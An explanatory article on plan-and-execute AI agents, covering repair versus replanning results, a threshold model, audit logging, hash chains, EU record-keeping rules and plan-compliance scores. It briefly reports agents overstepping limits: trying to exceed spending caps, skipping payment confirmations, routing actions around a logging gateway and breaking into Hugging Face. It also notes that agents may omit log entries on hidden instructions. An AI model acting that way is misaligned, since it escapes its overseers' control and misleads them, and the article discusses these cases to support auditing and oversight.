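| Method | Model | Solved, one disruption (%) | Correct refusals (%) | Solved, several disruptions (%) | Items kept (%) | Tokens per case |
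|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.0 | 100 | 93.0 | 65 / 57 | 1,369 / 1,594 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.1 | 68 | 85.5 | 65 / 57 | 938 / 1,086 |
| | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 88.5 | 98 | 84.0 | 65 / 57 | 999 / 1,173 |
| Hierarchical repair | None | 95.7 | 100 | 89.0 | 93 / 87 | 0 / 0 |
| Local editing | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.7 | 100 | 67.0 | 93 / 86 | 23,469 / 67,631 |
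| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.8 | 100 | 75.5 | 92 / 87 | 19,486 / 34,843 |
| | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 73.3 | 48 | 67.0 | 92 / 86 | 24,205 / 39,182 |

With one disruption, full replanning with Gemini and hierarchical repair had nearly the same number of correct outcomes, 485 and 484 out of 500. But on the 346 cases that both solved, full replanning changed 6.8 itinerary items on average, while hierarchical repair changed one. With full replanning, a traveller who had lost a single flight might also have received a new hotel and new activities.

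With several disruptions, full replanning with Gemini solved 186 of the 200 cases and hierarchical repair solved 178. Hierarchical repair reached the five-minute search limit in 12 of its 22 failures, so a faster search might have closed the gap. The median time for hierarchical repair was 2.3 seconds, but these long searches raised the average to 20 seconds.

Local editing made as few changes as hierarchical repair but failed more often. With one disruption, it used roughly 17 to 24 times as many tokens as full replanning. With Gemini, local editing solved 46 of 50 cases that combined a flight and a hotel disruption, but 19 of 50 that also had an attraction disruption. The two groups used different itineraries, so the extra disruption may not account for the whole drop.

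Full replanning might have kept more of the old itinerary if Yuan and colleagues had set the solver to favour it. The solver also did most of the planning, so the results don't show how well these models would write a new itinerary themselves. The perfect refusal rates don't show that models can recognise impossible tasks in general, since all 125 cases had the same kind of conflict. The tests covered only trips that hadn't started, and didn't include cancellation fees or partly completed bookings.

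### How far damage spreads

Yuan and colleagues' guidelines help with choosing a method, but they don't specify how much damage should make an agent switch from repair to replanning. Tewari derives a theoretical rule for this in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (November 2026) and tests it in simulation, not on working agents. Tewari is affiliated with Omega Venture Partners, an AI-focused investment firm, and discloses that the subject could affect the value of investments Tewari may hold.

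The theory measures damage by following the plan's dependencies. If a step fails, the agent has to recheck that step and every later step that relies on it, directly or through other steps. For the trip plan before any booking, the dependency column gives these totals:

| Step that fails | Later steps that rely on it | Steps affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Flight | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 6 |
| 2. Hotel | 4, 6, 7 | 4 |
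| 3. Registration | 6, 7 | 3 |
| 4. Transfer | 6, 7 | 3 |
| 5. Dinner | 7 | 2 |
| 6. Cost estimate | 7 | 2 |
| 7. Itinerary | none | 1 |

Let *r*<sub>i</sub> be the number of later steps that rely on step *i*. If each of the *n* steps is equally likely to fail, the average number of affected steps is

(1/*n*) × [(1 + *r*<sub>1</sub>) + (1 + *r*<sub>2</sub>) + … + (1 + *r*<sub>n</sub>)] = 1 + *R*/*n*

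Here *R* is the sum of the *r*<sub>i</sub>, which is the number of ordered pairs of steps joined by a dependency path. The trip plan has seven steps and *R* = 5 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 14, so a single failure affects three steps on average, including the failed step itself.

A plan's shape can change this average considerably. If no step relies on another, a failure affects only one step. In a single chain of 20 steps, a failure affects 10.5 steps on average. If the planner can arrange the same steps as four separate chains of five, the average falls to 3, so independent branches make a plan easier to repair.

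The average number of steps affected is only a rough guide for the trip, because some steps are more likely to fail than others. A closed restaurant affects two steps, a full hotel four and a withdrawn flight six. If these were the only disruptions and were equally likely, the average would be four. The count can also exaggerate the damage, since the cost estimate may not need to change if the agent finds another hotel at the same price.

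### The threshold between repair and replanning

Tewari defines the depth of the damage, *d*, as the share of the remaining steps that it affects. The agent then compares the value of three responses:

*U*<sub>repair</sub> = *V* − *L*(*d*) − *c*<sub>repair</sub>(*d*) − *s* · *n* · *x*<sub>repair</sub>(*d*)

*U*<sub>new</sub> = *V* − *c*<sub>new</sub> − *s* · *n* · *x*<sub>new</sub>

*U*<sub>give up</sub> = *W*

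*V* is the value of completing the best plan still available. *L* is the quality lost by patching the old plan instead of using that best plan, and the two *c* terms are the resources used to produce each revision. The two *x* terms are the share of the plan's *n* steps that each revision changes. *s* is the burden each changed step puts on the people who rely on the plan, such as a client who has to reschedule. *W* is the value of giving up.

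Repair takes more work the deeper the damage goes, while a new plan takes the same amount at any depth. Repair therefore takes less work when the damage is shallow, but there may be a depth *d*\* beyond which it always takes more. If there is, the agent should repair damage shallower than *d*\* and write a new plan for anything deeper.

Some invented values show how this works for the trip. Suppose that repair loses 20*d* in quality, costs 10*d* to produce and changes 0.6*d* of the plan, while a new plan costs 6 to produce and changes 0.8 of the plan. With seven steps, the two responses are equally good when

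20*d* + 10*d* + 7*s* × 0.6*d* = 6 + 7*s* × 0.8

Solving for *d* gives

*d*\* = (6 + 5.6*s*) / (30 + 4.2*s*)

The closed restaurant has a depth of 2/7, or 0.29. The full hotel has a depth of 0.57 and the withdrawn flight 0.86. The price of a change determines which of them the agent should repair:

| Price per changed step, *s* | Threshold, *d*\* | Closed restaurant | Full hotel | Withdrawn flight |
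|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | new plan | new plan | new plan |
| 2 | 0.45 | repair | new plan | new plan |
| 5 | 0.67 | repair | repair | new plan |

If there is no penalty for changing the plan, the agent writes a new one even when a restaurant closes. It repairs the plan only when sending the itinerary fails, which affects one step out of seven. With a penalty of 2 per change, it also repairs the restaurant booking, and with a penalty of 5, the hotel booking as well. Above about 17, it repairs everything, even a plan in which every step has failed. This follows from penalizing each change so heavily, though it seems absurd.

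### What cheaper planning does to the choice

Language models are making new plans easier to produce. If producing a new plan took no effort in the example, the threshold at a price of 5 would fall from 0.67 to 0.55, and the agent would replan for the full hotel instead of repairing. At a price of zero, the threshold would fall to zero and the agent would write a new plan after every disturbance. Tewari concludes that once planning takes no effort, the only reason left to keep a damaged plan is that others depend on it. A developer who wants stable plans would then need to count the changes in each revision and penalize them in the agent's objective.

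This conclusion assumes that a new plan is as good as any available. A language model's new plan may contain mistakes, while the old one has already been through the researcher's review and the automatic checks. In an appendix, Tewari lets both repair and replanning fail with some probability and still finds a single threshold. A developer would have to measure those probabilities, since a repair that usually works may be a better choice than a new plan that often fails.

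Approving a revised plan also takes the researcher effort, but this affects the choice between a repair and a new plan only if the effort grows with the number of changes. The fixed effort of opening and approving the plan after any revision is the same for both, though it gives the agent a reason to leave a slightly imperfect plan alone.

Tewari checked the mathematics in simulations of about 4,000 randomly generated cases and found no violations. The simulations don't show that real agents have costs of this form. Tewari supports the assumption that repair changes less by citing Fox and colleagues' tests on a set of delivery problems, in which repair changed 8.9 per cent of the actions in the original plan's first step and replanning changed 66.0 per cent. The travel study also fits this assumption.

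Tewari also argues that the travel study supports the threshold, because replanning beat repair only when there were several disruptions and the strongest replanner was used. This is weaker evidence, since the gap was eight cases and 12 of the repair program's failures were timeouts. Tewari placed the results on the theory's map by judgement, without fitting any of its numbers to the data. The values in the example are invented, so a developer shouldn't use 0.45 as a setting for a real agent.

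### When to investigate the damage

An agent may know that something has failed without knowing how serious it is. Finding out takes time and tool calls, and in Tewari's model it is worthwhile only if the answer could change what the agent does. Suppose the penalty for a change is 2 and an alert is equally likely to concern the restaurant or the flight. Without investigating, the agent's best choice is to write a new plan. If the problem turned out to be the restaurant, repair would be about 6 points better than a new plan. Since the chance of that is one half, investigating is worth about 3 points.

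If the alert could only be about the hotel or the flight, the agent would write a new plan either way, so investigating would have no value in the model. But the agent still needs to know which booking has failed, or the new plan might use it again. The model leaves this out because any new plan is assumed to fit the new situation.

### Stopping endless revision

An agent that can always revise its plan may never finish. It might replace a fully booked hotel with one too far from the venue, reject that one, and then return to the first hotel because its context no longer shows why it ruled that hotel out. To prevent such loops, the harness can give the replanner a list of failed options and reject any plan that reuses one, unless something relevant has changed.

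Ignoring small problems also helps. If the flight will land ten minutes late and every later step still works, changing the plan would probably do more harm than good. Tewari extends the threshold model to repeated disruptions and shows that, when every revision has a cost, the best policy can be to keep a plan that the agent wouldn't choose if starting again, and to revise it only once the mismatch has grown large enough. This justifies the bold agent's persistence, though the agent still has to monitor for changes that make a step unsafe or impossible.

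The extended model also includes "patch debt", a penalty that rises with each repair since the last complete plan. A trip plan with three replacement hotels and two revised pickup times may contain leftover assumptions that make the next repair harder. If the debt eventually exceeds the extra penalty for replanning, the agent should stop repairing and write a new plan. Otherwise, endless patching can be the best policy in the model. Tewari assumes that debt always grows but acknowledges that a repair that tidies the plan could reduce it.

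The harness should also set hard limits on money, time and total attempts for the whole task, because limits on separate responses can multiply. If it allows four attempts at a step, four versions of each plan and three complete plans, the agent could try to book a hotel 48 times. The harness should keep the counters in its own records, where a new plan can't reset them.

Reaching a limit doesn't prove that the task is impossible. Yuan and colleagues count a justified finding that no solution exists separately from a failure to find one, and the Lisbon agent should do the same. It should report that no flight and hotel together cost less than €1,500 only if it can justify that conclusion. Ten searches that found nothing under €1,500 may only mean that it should have searched elsewhere. It shouldn't quietly raise the budget in either case.

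Handing the task to a person can be the best choice even before the agent reaches a limit. Suppose, in the example, that handing the trip back scores 30 points less than completing the best available plan. With a penalty of 5 points per changed step, a new plan after the flight's withdrawal would lose 34 points and a repair about 44, so the agent should hand the trip back. It should still repair the hotel booking, which would lose about 29. With a penalty of 2, a new plan would lose about 17 points, so the agent should write one itself. The agent has more reason to ask first when a change would disturb other people more.

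A useful handover lists what the agent has booked and paid for, what it tried, why it stopped, which decisions the researcher needs to make, and any deadlines. If the hotel's free cancellation ends at midnight, the agent needs a pre-approved instruction for what to do if the researcher hasn't replied by then.

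## Recording plans and actions

When the agent hands the trip back, the researcher needs to know what it booked and paid for, and whether it followed the plan. The log therefore needs to include every version of the plan, every action, and the version in force when the agent took each action. Otherwise, a three-night hotel booking that the morning's plan required might look like a mistake when compared with the version written that afternoon.

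### What the log contains

A short log for the Lisbon trip might look like this:

| No. | Time | Plan and step | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | version 1 | Planner writes seven steps. Reason: first plan. |
| 2 | 09:12 | version 1 | Researcher approves version 1, with limits of €600 for the flight and €450 for the hotel. |
| 3 | 09:13 | version 1, step 1 | Buy flight, out Tuesday, back Friday, €600. Result: confirmed. |
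| 4 | 09:15 | version 1, step 2 | Book hotel A, Tuesday to Thursday nights, €480. Refused: over the limit. |
| 5 | 09:16 | version 1, step 2 | Book hotel B, same nights, €450. Result: confirmed, free cancellation. |
| 6 | 14:02 | version 1, monitoring | Read message from airline. Result: outbound flight moved to Wednesday. |
| 7 | 14:03 | version 2 | Planner changes the hotel nights, the pickup and the dinner. Reason: entry 6. |
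| 8 | 14:20 | version 2 | Researcher approves version 2. |
| 9 | 14:21 | version 2, step 2 | Drop Tuesday night at hotel B. Result: confirmed, new total €300. |

For each version of the plan, the log needs to include the full text, time, author, approval and reason for the change. If the researcher rewrites a step, the log should show the researcher as the author of that edit. The approval has to identify an exact version, because "approved the travel plan" could refer to version 1 or version 2. Version 2 takes effect at 14:20, so a call made at 14:10 would belong to version 1. The harness should attach the version number to each call when sending it, because the result may come back after the plan has changed.

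Either the harness or the model can link an action to a plan step. If the harness dispatches the steps, it can record which one is running. If the model works from a plan in its context, the model has to name the step, and it could wrongly label a second flight purchase "step 2". The log should therefore record whether the harness or the model supplied the label. Entry 6 doesn't belong to any step, and marking it as monitoring keeps a reviewer from mistaking it for a stray action.

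Entry 4 is the only evidence that the agent tried to exceed its limit, but a list of bookings would leave it out because the attempt changed nothing outside the agent. *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) describes a similar example from a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow. An agent with permission to issue refunds under $25 tried to issue one for $40, and a control outside the model stopped it.

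Each line of the table summarises a longer entry. Entry 5 might read in full:

```
plan and step:  version 1, step 2 (label supplied by harness)
call:           book_hotel(hotel B, Tue-Thu nights, max_charge=450)
permission:     entry 2; hotel limit €450
result:         confirmed, €450, free cancellation
model input:    saved copy 0005, with its fingerprint
versions:       model, harness, tools, settings
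```

The saved input contains everything the model had read when it chose the call, including its instructions and any web pages. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) recommends saving it just before the harness calls the model, because that is the only time it exists in one place. If the provider reveals the model's reasoning, the harness can save that too. Otherwise, the input and tool descriptions still show a reviewer what information the model had. The model version and settings matter because a later model or a changed setting might lead to a different action from the same input. Darinor's list of fields omits the plan's version and approval, so a plan-and-execute agent's records need fields for both.

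### Why the harness writes it

Every input and tool call passes through the harness, so the harness can record them without relying on the model. If a developer instead gives the agent a logging tool and tells it to record its own actions, the agent might forget, describe an action wrongly, or obey a hidden instruction to leave something out.

The agent's final summary has the same weakness. The model generates it from whatever remains in its context, and a sentence such as "I booked a hotel within your budget" can be true while omitting the attempt to spend €480. The log should include the summary as a statement to check against the other entries. Neely thinks a chat log is enough for an agent that drafts summaries or books meetings, but not for one that spends money, commits a business to something or advises a customer. The Lisbon agent spends money from its first booking, so by Neely's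 standard it needs more than a chat log.

The agent needs to read its past results to replan, so the harness can give it a working copy of them and send the log to separate storage that none of the agent's tools can reach. Darinor recommends giving the running system a credential that can only add entries and giving reviewers a different one for reading them.

A harness can record only what passes through it. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested two agent systems with an external gateway that checked and logged tool calls. When the systems' built-in shell, file and web tools were left on, the model used those for the sensitive action and never used the gateway, so the gateway's log would have had no entry for the action. The developer has to disable tools that bypass the gateway or record their use as well.

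Crashes can also leave gaps in the record. If the harness writes an entry only after a payment goes through, a crash between the two leaves the payment unrecorded. It is safer to write one entry before the call and another when the result arrives. If the second entry is missing, the reviewer knows to check with the airline whether the payment went through.

### Hash chains

Append-only storage accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. It protects the log from the agent, though an administrator may still be able to get around it. A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and in a chain each fingerprint also depends on the previous one:

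*h*<sub>i</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>i−1</sub>, *e*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *e*<sub>i</sub> is entry *i*, *h*<sub>i</sub> is its fingerprint and *H* is the hash function. A toy version shows how this works. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the price in the new entry, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. Starting from zero, three bookings give these fingerprints:

| Entry | Price | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if the hotel price becomes €400 |
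|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | €600 | 18 | 18 |
| Hotel | €450 | 91 | 41 |
| Registration | €350 | 17 | 55 |

If someone changes the hotel price to €400 but not the fingerprints, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 41 instead of the 91 in the log. It is easy to find a change that the toy function misses, since a price of €353 would also give 91. With a real function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry with the same fingerprint.

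Someone who controls the whole file can still change the price and then replace both later fingerprints with 41 and 55, which leaves the chain consistent. Kodathala notes that such a rewrite is detectable only if somebody has stored the latest fingerprint elsewhere. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source logging package whose developer, Brian Kuan, proposes that an outside witness periodically store the number of entries and the latest fingerprint. If the witness had stored "three entries, 17", the rewritten log ending in 55 would fail the check. The witness must be independent of the operator, and Kuan hopes to fund the package by selling the witness service.

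*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also warns that a log kept entirely by the operator still requires trust in the operator. It points to existing techniques such as timestamps issued by a trusted third party and Certificate Transparency, a public append-only log of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Both can work with a fingerprint of the agent's log, so the operator doesn't have to publish the log. With any method, entries are protected only once their fingerprint leaves the operator's control. If the operator sends a fingerprint to an outside witness every hour, it could still rewrite up to an hour of entries unnoticed.

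A chain can't prove that the harness recorded everything, or that an entry was true when the harness wrote it. If the harness had never written the refusal in entry 4, the remaining entries would still form a valid chain, and the witness would store its fingerprint as usual. The researcher can check payments against a card statement and bookings against the airline's records. A refused call leaves no trace at the bank or the airline, so it is the easiest kind of entry to omit undetected.

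A lack of log entries is also ambiguous. OpenTelemetry (2026), an open-source project that sets standards for monitoring software, notes that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that reporting stopped. A harness can write a short entry at regular intervals, even when the agent is idle, so that an outage shows up as a gap.

### Whether standard formats have a place for a plan

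OpenTelemetry represents a run as a trace, which is a tree of named operations called spans, each with a start and an end. In OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, one span covers the whole agent run, and the spans beneath it cover each model call and tool call. Several coding agents already export data through OpenTelemetry. By default, OpenTelemetry's generative AI data leaves out prompts and tool arguments because they may be sensitive. A default trace of the Lisbon trip could therefore show that the hotel tool ran for two seconds but not which nights it booked or at what price. Monitoring systems also often keep only a sample of traces, which is enough for measuring speed but not for an audit.

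Until recently, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* had no standard way to mark planning. It listed operations such as calling a model, invoking an agent and executing a tool, but a call that wrote a plan looked like any other model call. In April 2026, *Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation* (Krishnachaitanyakc, 2026) proposed a "plan" span so that an operator could tell whether a wrong answer came from bad planning or bad execution. The proposal added no new fields and left details such as the number of steps for later.

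By August, the OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions included a plan operation (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). They had moved to their own repository in June and had no official release there as of 21 August. A plan span records when planning happened and how long it took. A developer would need custom fields to record who approved version 2 of a plan or which step a payment was for. Darinor advises against making essential evidence depend on experimental names.

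PROV, the provenance model of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), suits those relationships better. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) explains that its three core classes are entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or software responsible), so the researcher counts as an agent too. Since 2013, PROV has treated a plan as a kind of entity. It can link an activity to both the agent responsible and the plan that agent was following, and it can record that one entity is a revision of another.

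In PROV, the hotel booking would be an activity by the executor under version 1, and version 2 would be a revision of version 1. Each step would need its own identifier for the log to link actions to steps as well as to the whole plan. The reason for a revision is harder to express. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) finds that PROV covers using, generating and deriving data, but has only weak versions of relations such as one item invalidating another. PROV has no direct way to record that evidence supports or contradicts a claim. It could record that the planner used the airline's message to write version 2, but would need an extension to record that the message contradicted version 1's arrival date.

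### The EU's record-keeping duties

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 12, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring once the system is in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that deploy these systems to keep any logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. None of these articles mentions plans, so a system could comply without storing one.

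These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. The Annex III date had been 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, Annex III covers uses such as employment, education and credit assessment. It would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants, but not one that books a researcher's travel.

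Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The 2026 regulation also lets the Commission's AI Office order operators under its supervision to keep any data and documents the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. An operator may therefore have to suspend its normal deletion schedule.

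### Retention, privacy and cost

The model provider's copy is a poor substitute for a log. Darinor reports that OpenAI keeps API data for 30 days by default, and not at all for customers on zero-retention terms. A dispute over a hotel refund could easily start later than that. The developer has to keep its own log long enough to cover refunds and expense claims, without keeping the researcher's personal data indefinitely.

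The saved inputs may include a passport number, the client's emails and the contents of every page the agent opened. Halo-record logs a hash and a redacted summary instead of the raw arguments. It redacts by matching common patterns of secrets and personal data, which can miss data in an unusual format. It can also remove details the audit needs, since a reviewer can't check a payment against a €450 limit if the amount is gone. A reasonable compromise is to keep the fields the plan restricts, such as prices, dates and recipients, readable and to encrypt the rest.

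Hashing alone doesn't hide a value that is easy to guess. Someone who has the hash of a whole-euro price below €1,500 can hash every possible price and look for the match. Appending a long random number to the value before hashing prevents this, as long as the number stays secret.

Kodathala's system keeps a log that nobody can change but still allows personal data to be deleted, by clearing the encrypted contents of an entry and leaving the entry itself in the chain. The chain therefore has to cover a fingerprint of the contents rather than the contents themselves. After a deletion, a reviewer can still confirm that the entry existed and when, but can no longer read what it contained.

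Text takes little storage if the harness avoids saving duplicates. In the earlier example of a 20-step trip, the step-by-step agent read 135,000 tokens, but only 11,500 of them were new. At about four bytes per token, saving the whole input at every call takes 540 kilobytes per trip, or 54 gigabytes for 100,000 trips. Saving each new piece once takes 46 kilobytes per trip, or 4.6 gigabytes in total. Saving 20 screenshots per trip, at one megabyte each, would add 2,000 gigabytes across those 100,000 trips.

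Reading the log may be harder than storing it. Zorz calculates that one person reading an action per minute would need twelve days without a break to get through the roughly 17,600 actions of an agent that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Few operators can spare that much time for routine runs, so software has to do at least the first pass. It can do this only if the harness has stored versions, steps and limits as separate fields rather than as prose.

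## Comparing the record with the plan

With a complete log, an auditor can compare what the agent did with what it planned. Software can do most of the comparison and summarise the result as a score. But a harmless change of order can produce a worse score than a payment nobody approved, so the auditor also needs a list of the differences.

### From log entries to differences

An auditor selects the plan that was active when each action occurred, maps the action to a step in that plan, compares the two, and sorts the differences by consequence.

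```
for each action in the log:
    plan = version in force when the harness sent the call
    step = the step of that plan the action carries out, or none
    check the step's order, dependencies, limits and result
for each version of the plan:
    list the steps that were due but never carried out
sort all the differences by consequence
```

Suppose that in another run of the Lisbon trip, the researcher approves the original seven-step plan and the agent never revises it. Grouped by step, the log looks like this:

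```
plan:  1 flight, 2 hotel, 3 registration, 4 transfer,
       5 dinner, 6 cost estimate, 7 itinerary
log:   1 flight, 3 registration, 2 hotel, travel insurance (€45),
       5 dinner, 7 itinerary
```

The harness in this run limited only the flight and hotel payments, so it let the insurance purchase through.

Each item in the log may stand for a dozen tool calls, since searching for rooms and booking one both belong to step 2. If the harness dispatched the steps, its labels already show which calls belong to which step. Otherwise, the auditor needs rules for matching them. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, classified writing a new test as reproducing the bug if it came before the agent edited the program, and as validating the fix if it came afterwards. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels agreed almost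 perfectly with the software's (kappa 0.99). All 320 were the first action of their kind in a run, so the check is less informative about later actions. Labelling single actions seems much easier than judging whether a whole run followed its plan, where the two human raters described earlier had a kappa of only 0.35.

An action can match the right step and still be wrong, as when the agent books the right hotel for the wrong week. *COVENANT* (2026) therefore distinguishes taking a path the workflow doesn't permit from carrying out a chosen step incorrectly. It also allows a workflow to have several valid paths. The auditor has to know whether the agent must follow the order in which the plan lists the steps.

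### Scores for coverage, order and additions

Liu and colleagues calculate three scores. Let Φ be the set of *m* steps in the plan, and let *A* be the set of distinct steps in the log, including any unplanned ones.

Plan phase compliance measures coverage, the share of planned steps that the agent carried out:

PPC = |Φ ∩ *A*| / |Φ|

Plan order compliance takes the first occurrence of each planned step and finds the largest group that occurred in the planned order. If that group has *L* steps, then

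POC = *L* / *m*

Plan phase fidelity falls when the agent adds kinds of action that aren't in the plan:

PPF = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ *A*|

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three measures, (PPC × POC × PPF)<sup>1/3</sup>, so a high score on one can't fully make up for a low score on another. If the agent carries out none of the planned steps, the overall score is zero.

On the Lisbon trip, the agent carried out five of the seven steps, so PPC = 5/7. The largest group in the planned order has four steps, for example flight, hotel, dinner and itinerary, so POC = 4/7. The insurance adds an eighth kind of action to the seven in the plan, so PPF = 7/8. The overall score is 0.71. Changing one thing about the run at a time shows what the score responds to:

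| Run | PPC | POC | PPF | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As logged | 5/7 | 4/7 | 7/8 | 0.71 |
| Without the insurance | 5/7 | 4/7 | 1 | 0.74 |
| With the hotel before the registration | 5/7 | 5/7 | 7/8 | 0.76 |
| With steps 4 and 6 carried out in their places | 1 | 6/7 | 7/8 | 0.91 |
| With a second €600 flight ticket | 5/7 | 4/7 | 7/8 | 0.71 |

Restoring the order of two independent bookings raises the score more than removing an unapproved payment. Buying a second ticket doesn't lower the score, because the formulas don't count repeated steps. That makes sense for programming, where an agent often has good reason to return to the code after a failed test, but it is a serious weakness when repeating a step costs money. The formulas also penalize an omitted step twice, since it lowers both coverage and order.

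### Coding agents under eight plans

Liu and colleagues applied these scores to 21,120 trajectories of SWE-agent, a system for fixing bugs in software. They ran it with GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, none of which is among the strongest models of late 2026. The standard plan in the prompt told the agent to navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. The main tests used 497 bugs from SWE-bench Verified and compared eight settings:

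| Plan in the prompt | Effect on bugs fixed, compared with the standard plan |
|---|---|
| Standard plan | – |
| No plan | fewer with all four models, especially DeepSeek-R1 |
| Reproduction removed | fewer with all four models |
| Validation removed | far fewer with GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | slightly fewer with GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, a larger drop with DeepSeek-V3 |
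| Summary of changes added at the end | little change, except a large drop with DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch moved before reproduction | 196 instead of 191 with DeepSeek-V3, moderately fewer with GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | more with all four models |

The standard plan therefore beat having no plan, but a plan with a missing step could be worse than none, possibly because it discourages the model from doing something useful it would otherwise have done. In the trajectories, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often reproduced the bug without any instructions, but they did so less consistently when the plan listed the other steps and left that one out.

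DeepSeek-R1's results are weaker evidence for this explanation. It wrote malformed tool calls on 349 of the bugs without the reproduction step, and on 413 when the plan ended with a summary. These errors often stopped its runs, so its low success reflects its handling of tools more than the missing step.

Some departures from the plan looked like sensible adaptation. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easier bugs, whose reports likely gave the location of the problem, and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. Its unsuccessful runs therefore tended to have slightly higher compliance than its successful ones, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, successful runs had significantly higher compliance. Runs that broke off early could explain part of that relationship, since they cover few of the plan's steps and also leave the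 bug unfixed.

Without a plan, each model also fixed 11 to 34 bugs that it hadn't fixed with the standard plan. Repeated runs showed that many of these were due to chance, leaving 4 to 16 per model. In the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected, the agent with a plan wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug and then kept changing the patch to pass it. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Liu and colleagues warn that the model may have seen the answer in training.

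Reminders every five steps raised the number of bugs fixed with all four models, but clearly raised compliance only with DeepSeek-V3, so better compliance can't fully explain the improvement. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reminders may also have helped by drawing the agent back from irrelevant parts of the code.

Compliance fell by an average of 13 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs that the models are less likely to have seen in training. Agents spent much of their effort on these bugs navigating and patching, often without reaching validation. This result comes from only 31 bugs, chosen from 266 because at least one of the models had fixed them with the standard plan.

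The scores also depend on what the plan mentions. Devstral-small often ran a program's existing tests without being told to. Its fidelity was about 0.8 under the plan that ended with a summary and 1.0 under the plan that included existing tests. A low score can mean that the plan left out something useful. Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance as a signal for monitoring and training, and advise against maximizing it.

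### Alignment from process mining

Before language-model agents existed, companies already wanted to know whether invoices, loans or hospital admissions had gone through the prescribed process. The field of process mining studies such questions using event logs. *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis* (van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen, 2012) describes checking a log by replaying it on a model of the process.

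The usual method today is alignment, according to *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025). It finds the permitted sequence closest to the log and matches the two item by item. An action with no counterpart in the permitted sequence is a log move, and a required step with no counterpart in the log is a model move. For the trip, one of the best alignments with the strict seven-step sequence is:

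```
log:   1   –   3   2   insurance   –   5   –   7
plan:  1   2   3   –   –           4   5   6   7
```

*I Will Survive* (2022) gives the usual costs as 1 for each mismatch and 0 for each match. This alignment has five mismatches, so its cost is 5. Two are for the hotel, which is missing from its planned place and appears later as an extra action. The other three are for the insurance, the transfer and the cost estimate.

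The fitness score divides this cost by the worst possible cost and subtracts the result from 1. In the worst case, none of the seven planned steps would match any of the six logged actions, for a cost of 13:

fitness = 1 − 5/13 = 0.62

If the plan permits steps 2 and 3 in either order, the hotel matches and the cost falls to 3:

fitness = 1 − 3/13 = 0.77

Both calculations score the same actions. The dependency column supports the second calculation, because neither step depends on the other. Using the whole dependency graph as the model also gives 0.77, and the auditor doesn't have to list every permitted order. Finding the best alignment can take a lot of computation when there are many permitted sequences, but that isn't a concern with seven steps.

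Alignment handles repeated actions better than the previous scores do. A second flight purchase would add one log move and lower the strict fitness from 0.62 to 0.57, which is still a small penalty for wasting €600.

A high score can also hide a serious omission if nearly everything else matches. In *Beyond Task Success*, Huang, Chua and Wang (2026) tested a multi-agent payment system with 18 models in a total of 90,000 runs. Their score compares the handovers between agents with the expected sequence. A correct payment involved ten handovers, including two to and from an agent that asked the user to confirm. Some runs skipped the confirmation and made only the other eight handovers. These runs had a recall of 8/10 and a precision of 8/8, which combine to a score of 0.89.

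Ten of the models sometimes skipped confirmation. GPT-4.1 completed every payment task correctly and averaged 99.96 per cent on the new score. Each skipped confirmation lowers a run's score by about 11 points, so that average implies four or five skips in its 1,250 payment runs. Huang and colleagues call the skipping systematic, but by the same calculation Qwen2.5-32B did it only about once. An average of 99.96 would still reassure most readers, although a customer whose payment went through without confirmation would have reason to complain. Reporting the number of unconfirmed payments would be more useful.

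Changing the penalties can make such omissions more visible. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) mentions cost functions that treat some steps as milestones and impose a very large penalty for omitting them. An auditor could also put a large penalty on unapproved payments. If the insurance had a penalty of 10, the fitness with either order allowed would fall from 0.77 to 1 − 12/22, or 0.45. However, someone has to choose the penalty, and the score still doesn't identify the problem.

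### Rules about what must happen when

Instead of comparing the log with a complete sequence, an auditor can write rules that the sequence has to satisfy. Temporal logic provides a precise notation for this. In Elkoussy and Perez (2026), *AgentLTL*, one example is

G(search → F cite)

G means "at every point" and F means "at some point from then on", so every search must eventually be followed by a citation. Other rules can refer to a call's inputs, the number of calls or the text a tool returned. The software checks the rules against the log without using a language model.

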